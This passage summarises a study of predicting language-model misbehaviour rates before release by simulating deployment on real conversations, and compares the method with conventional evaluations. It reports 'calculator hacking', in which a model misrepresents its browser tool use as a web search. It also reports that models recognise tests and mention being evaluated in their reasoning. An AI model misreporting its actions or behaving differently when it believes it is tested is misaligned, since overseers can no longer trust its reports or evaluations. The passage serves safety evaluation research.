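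*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI compared predicted rates of misbehaviour with the rates after release. To make the predictions, OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next response. An AI grader then measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour appeared. After release, the same grader measured the rates in real use. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and several GPT-5 models.

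The predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Most of the large errors seem to have come from differences between the simulated and real software. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

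Williams and colleagues also tested OpenAI's existing evaluations, which were made up of prompts that had caused trouble before. Among the kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, these evaluations predicted the direction of the change correctly 54 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the simulation. A surrogate model fitted to reviews of this kind could predict their results perfectly and still be wrong about real use. However, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well overall as the simulation, because many rates barely changed.

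Conventional tests are also easy for a model to recognise. When asked whether a conversation was a test or real use, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9 percent of conversations from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations. In two groups of alignment tests, the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 1.2 and 26.8 percent of cases, compared with 0.018 percent in real use. The rates for simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones. Adding such simulations to a full review should therefore make it harder for a model to behave differently when it is being tested.

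Simulation is limited by its grader, which often has to rely on the model's written reasoning being honest to detect deception. It also tends to miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

Results from real use could serve as another level of fidelity above the full review. The surrogate model would then need a second scale factor and a second discrepancy, both estimated from the few models the developer has released. Williams and colleagues did something similar for their comparison when they fitted a line, on logarithmic scales, relating earlier models' evaluation results to their rates in real use. But the developer has such data only for models that people use, so when it passes a model for internal work, it needs to monitor that work. The researchers have also begun to test simulation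 in that setting, with about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using the company's coding agent.
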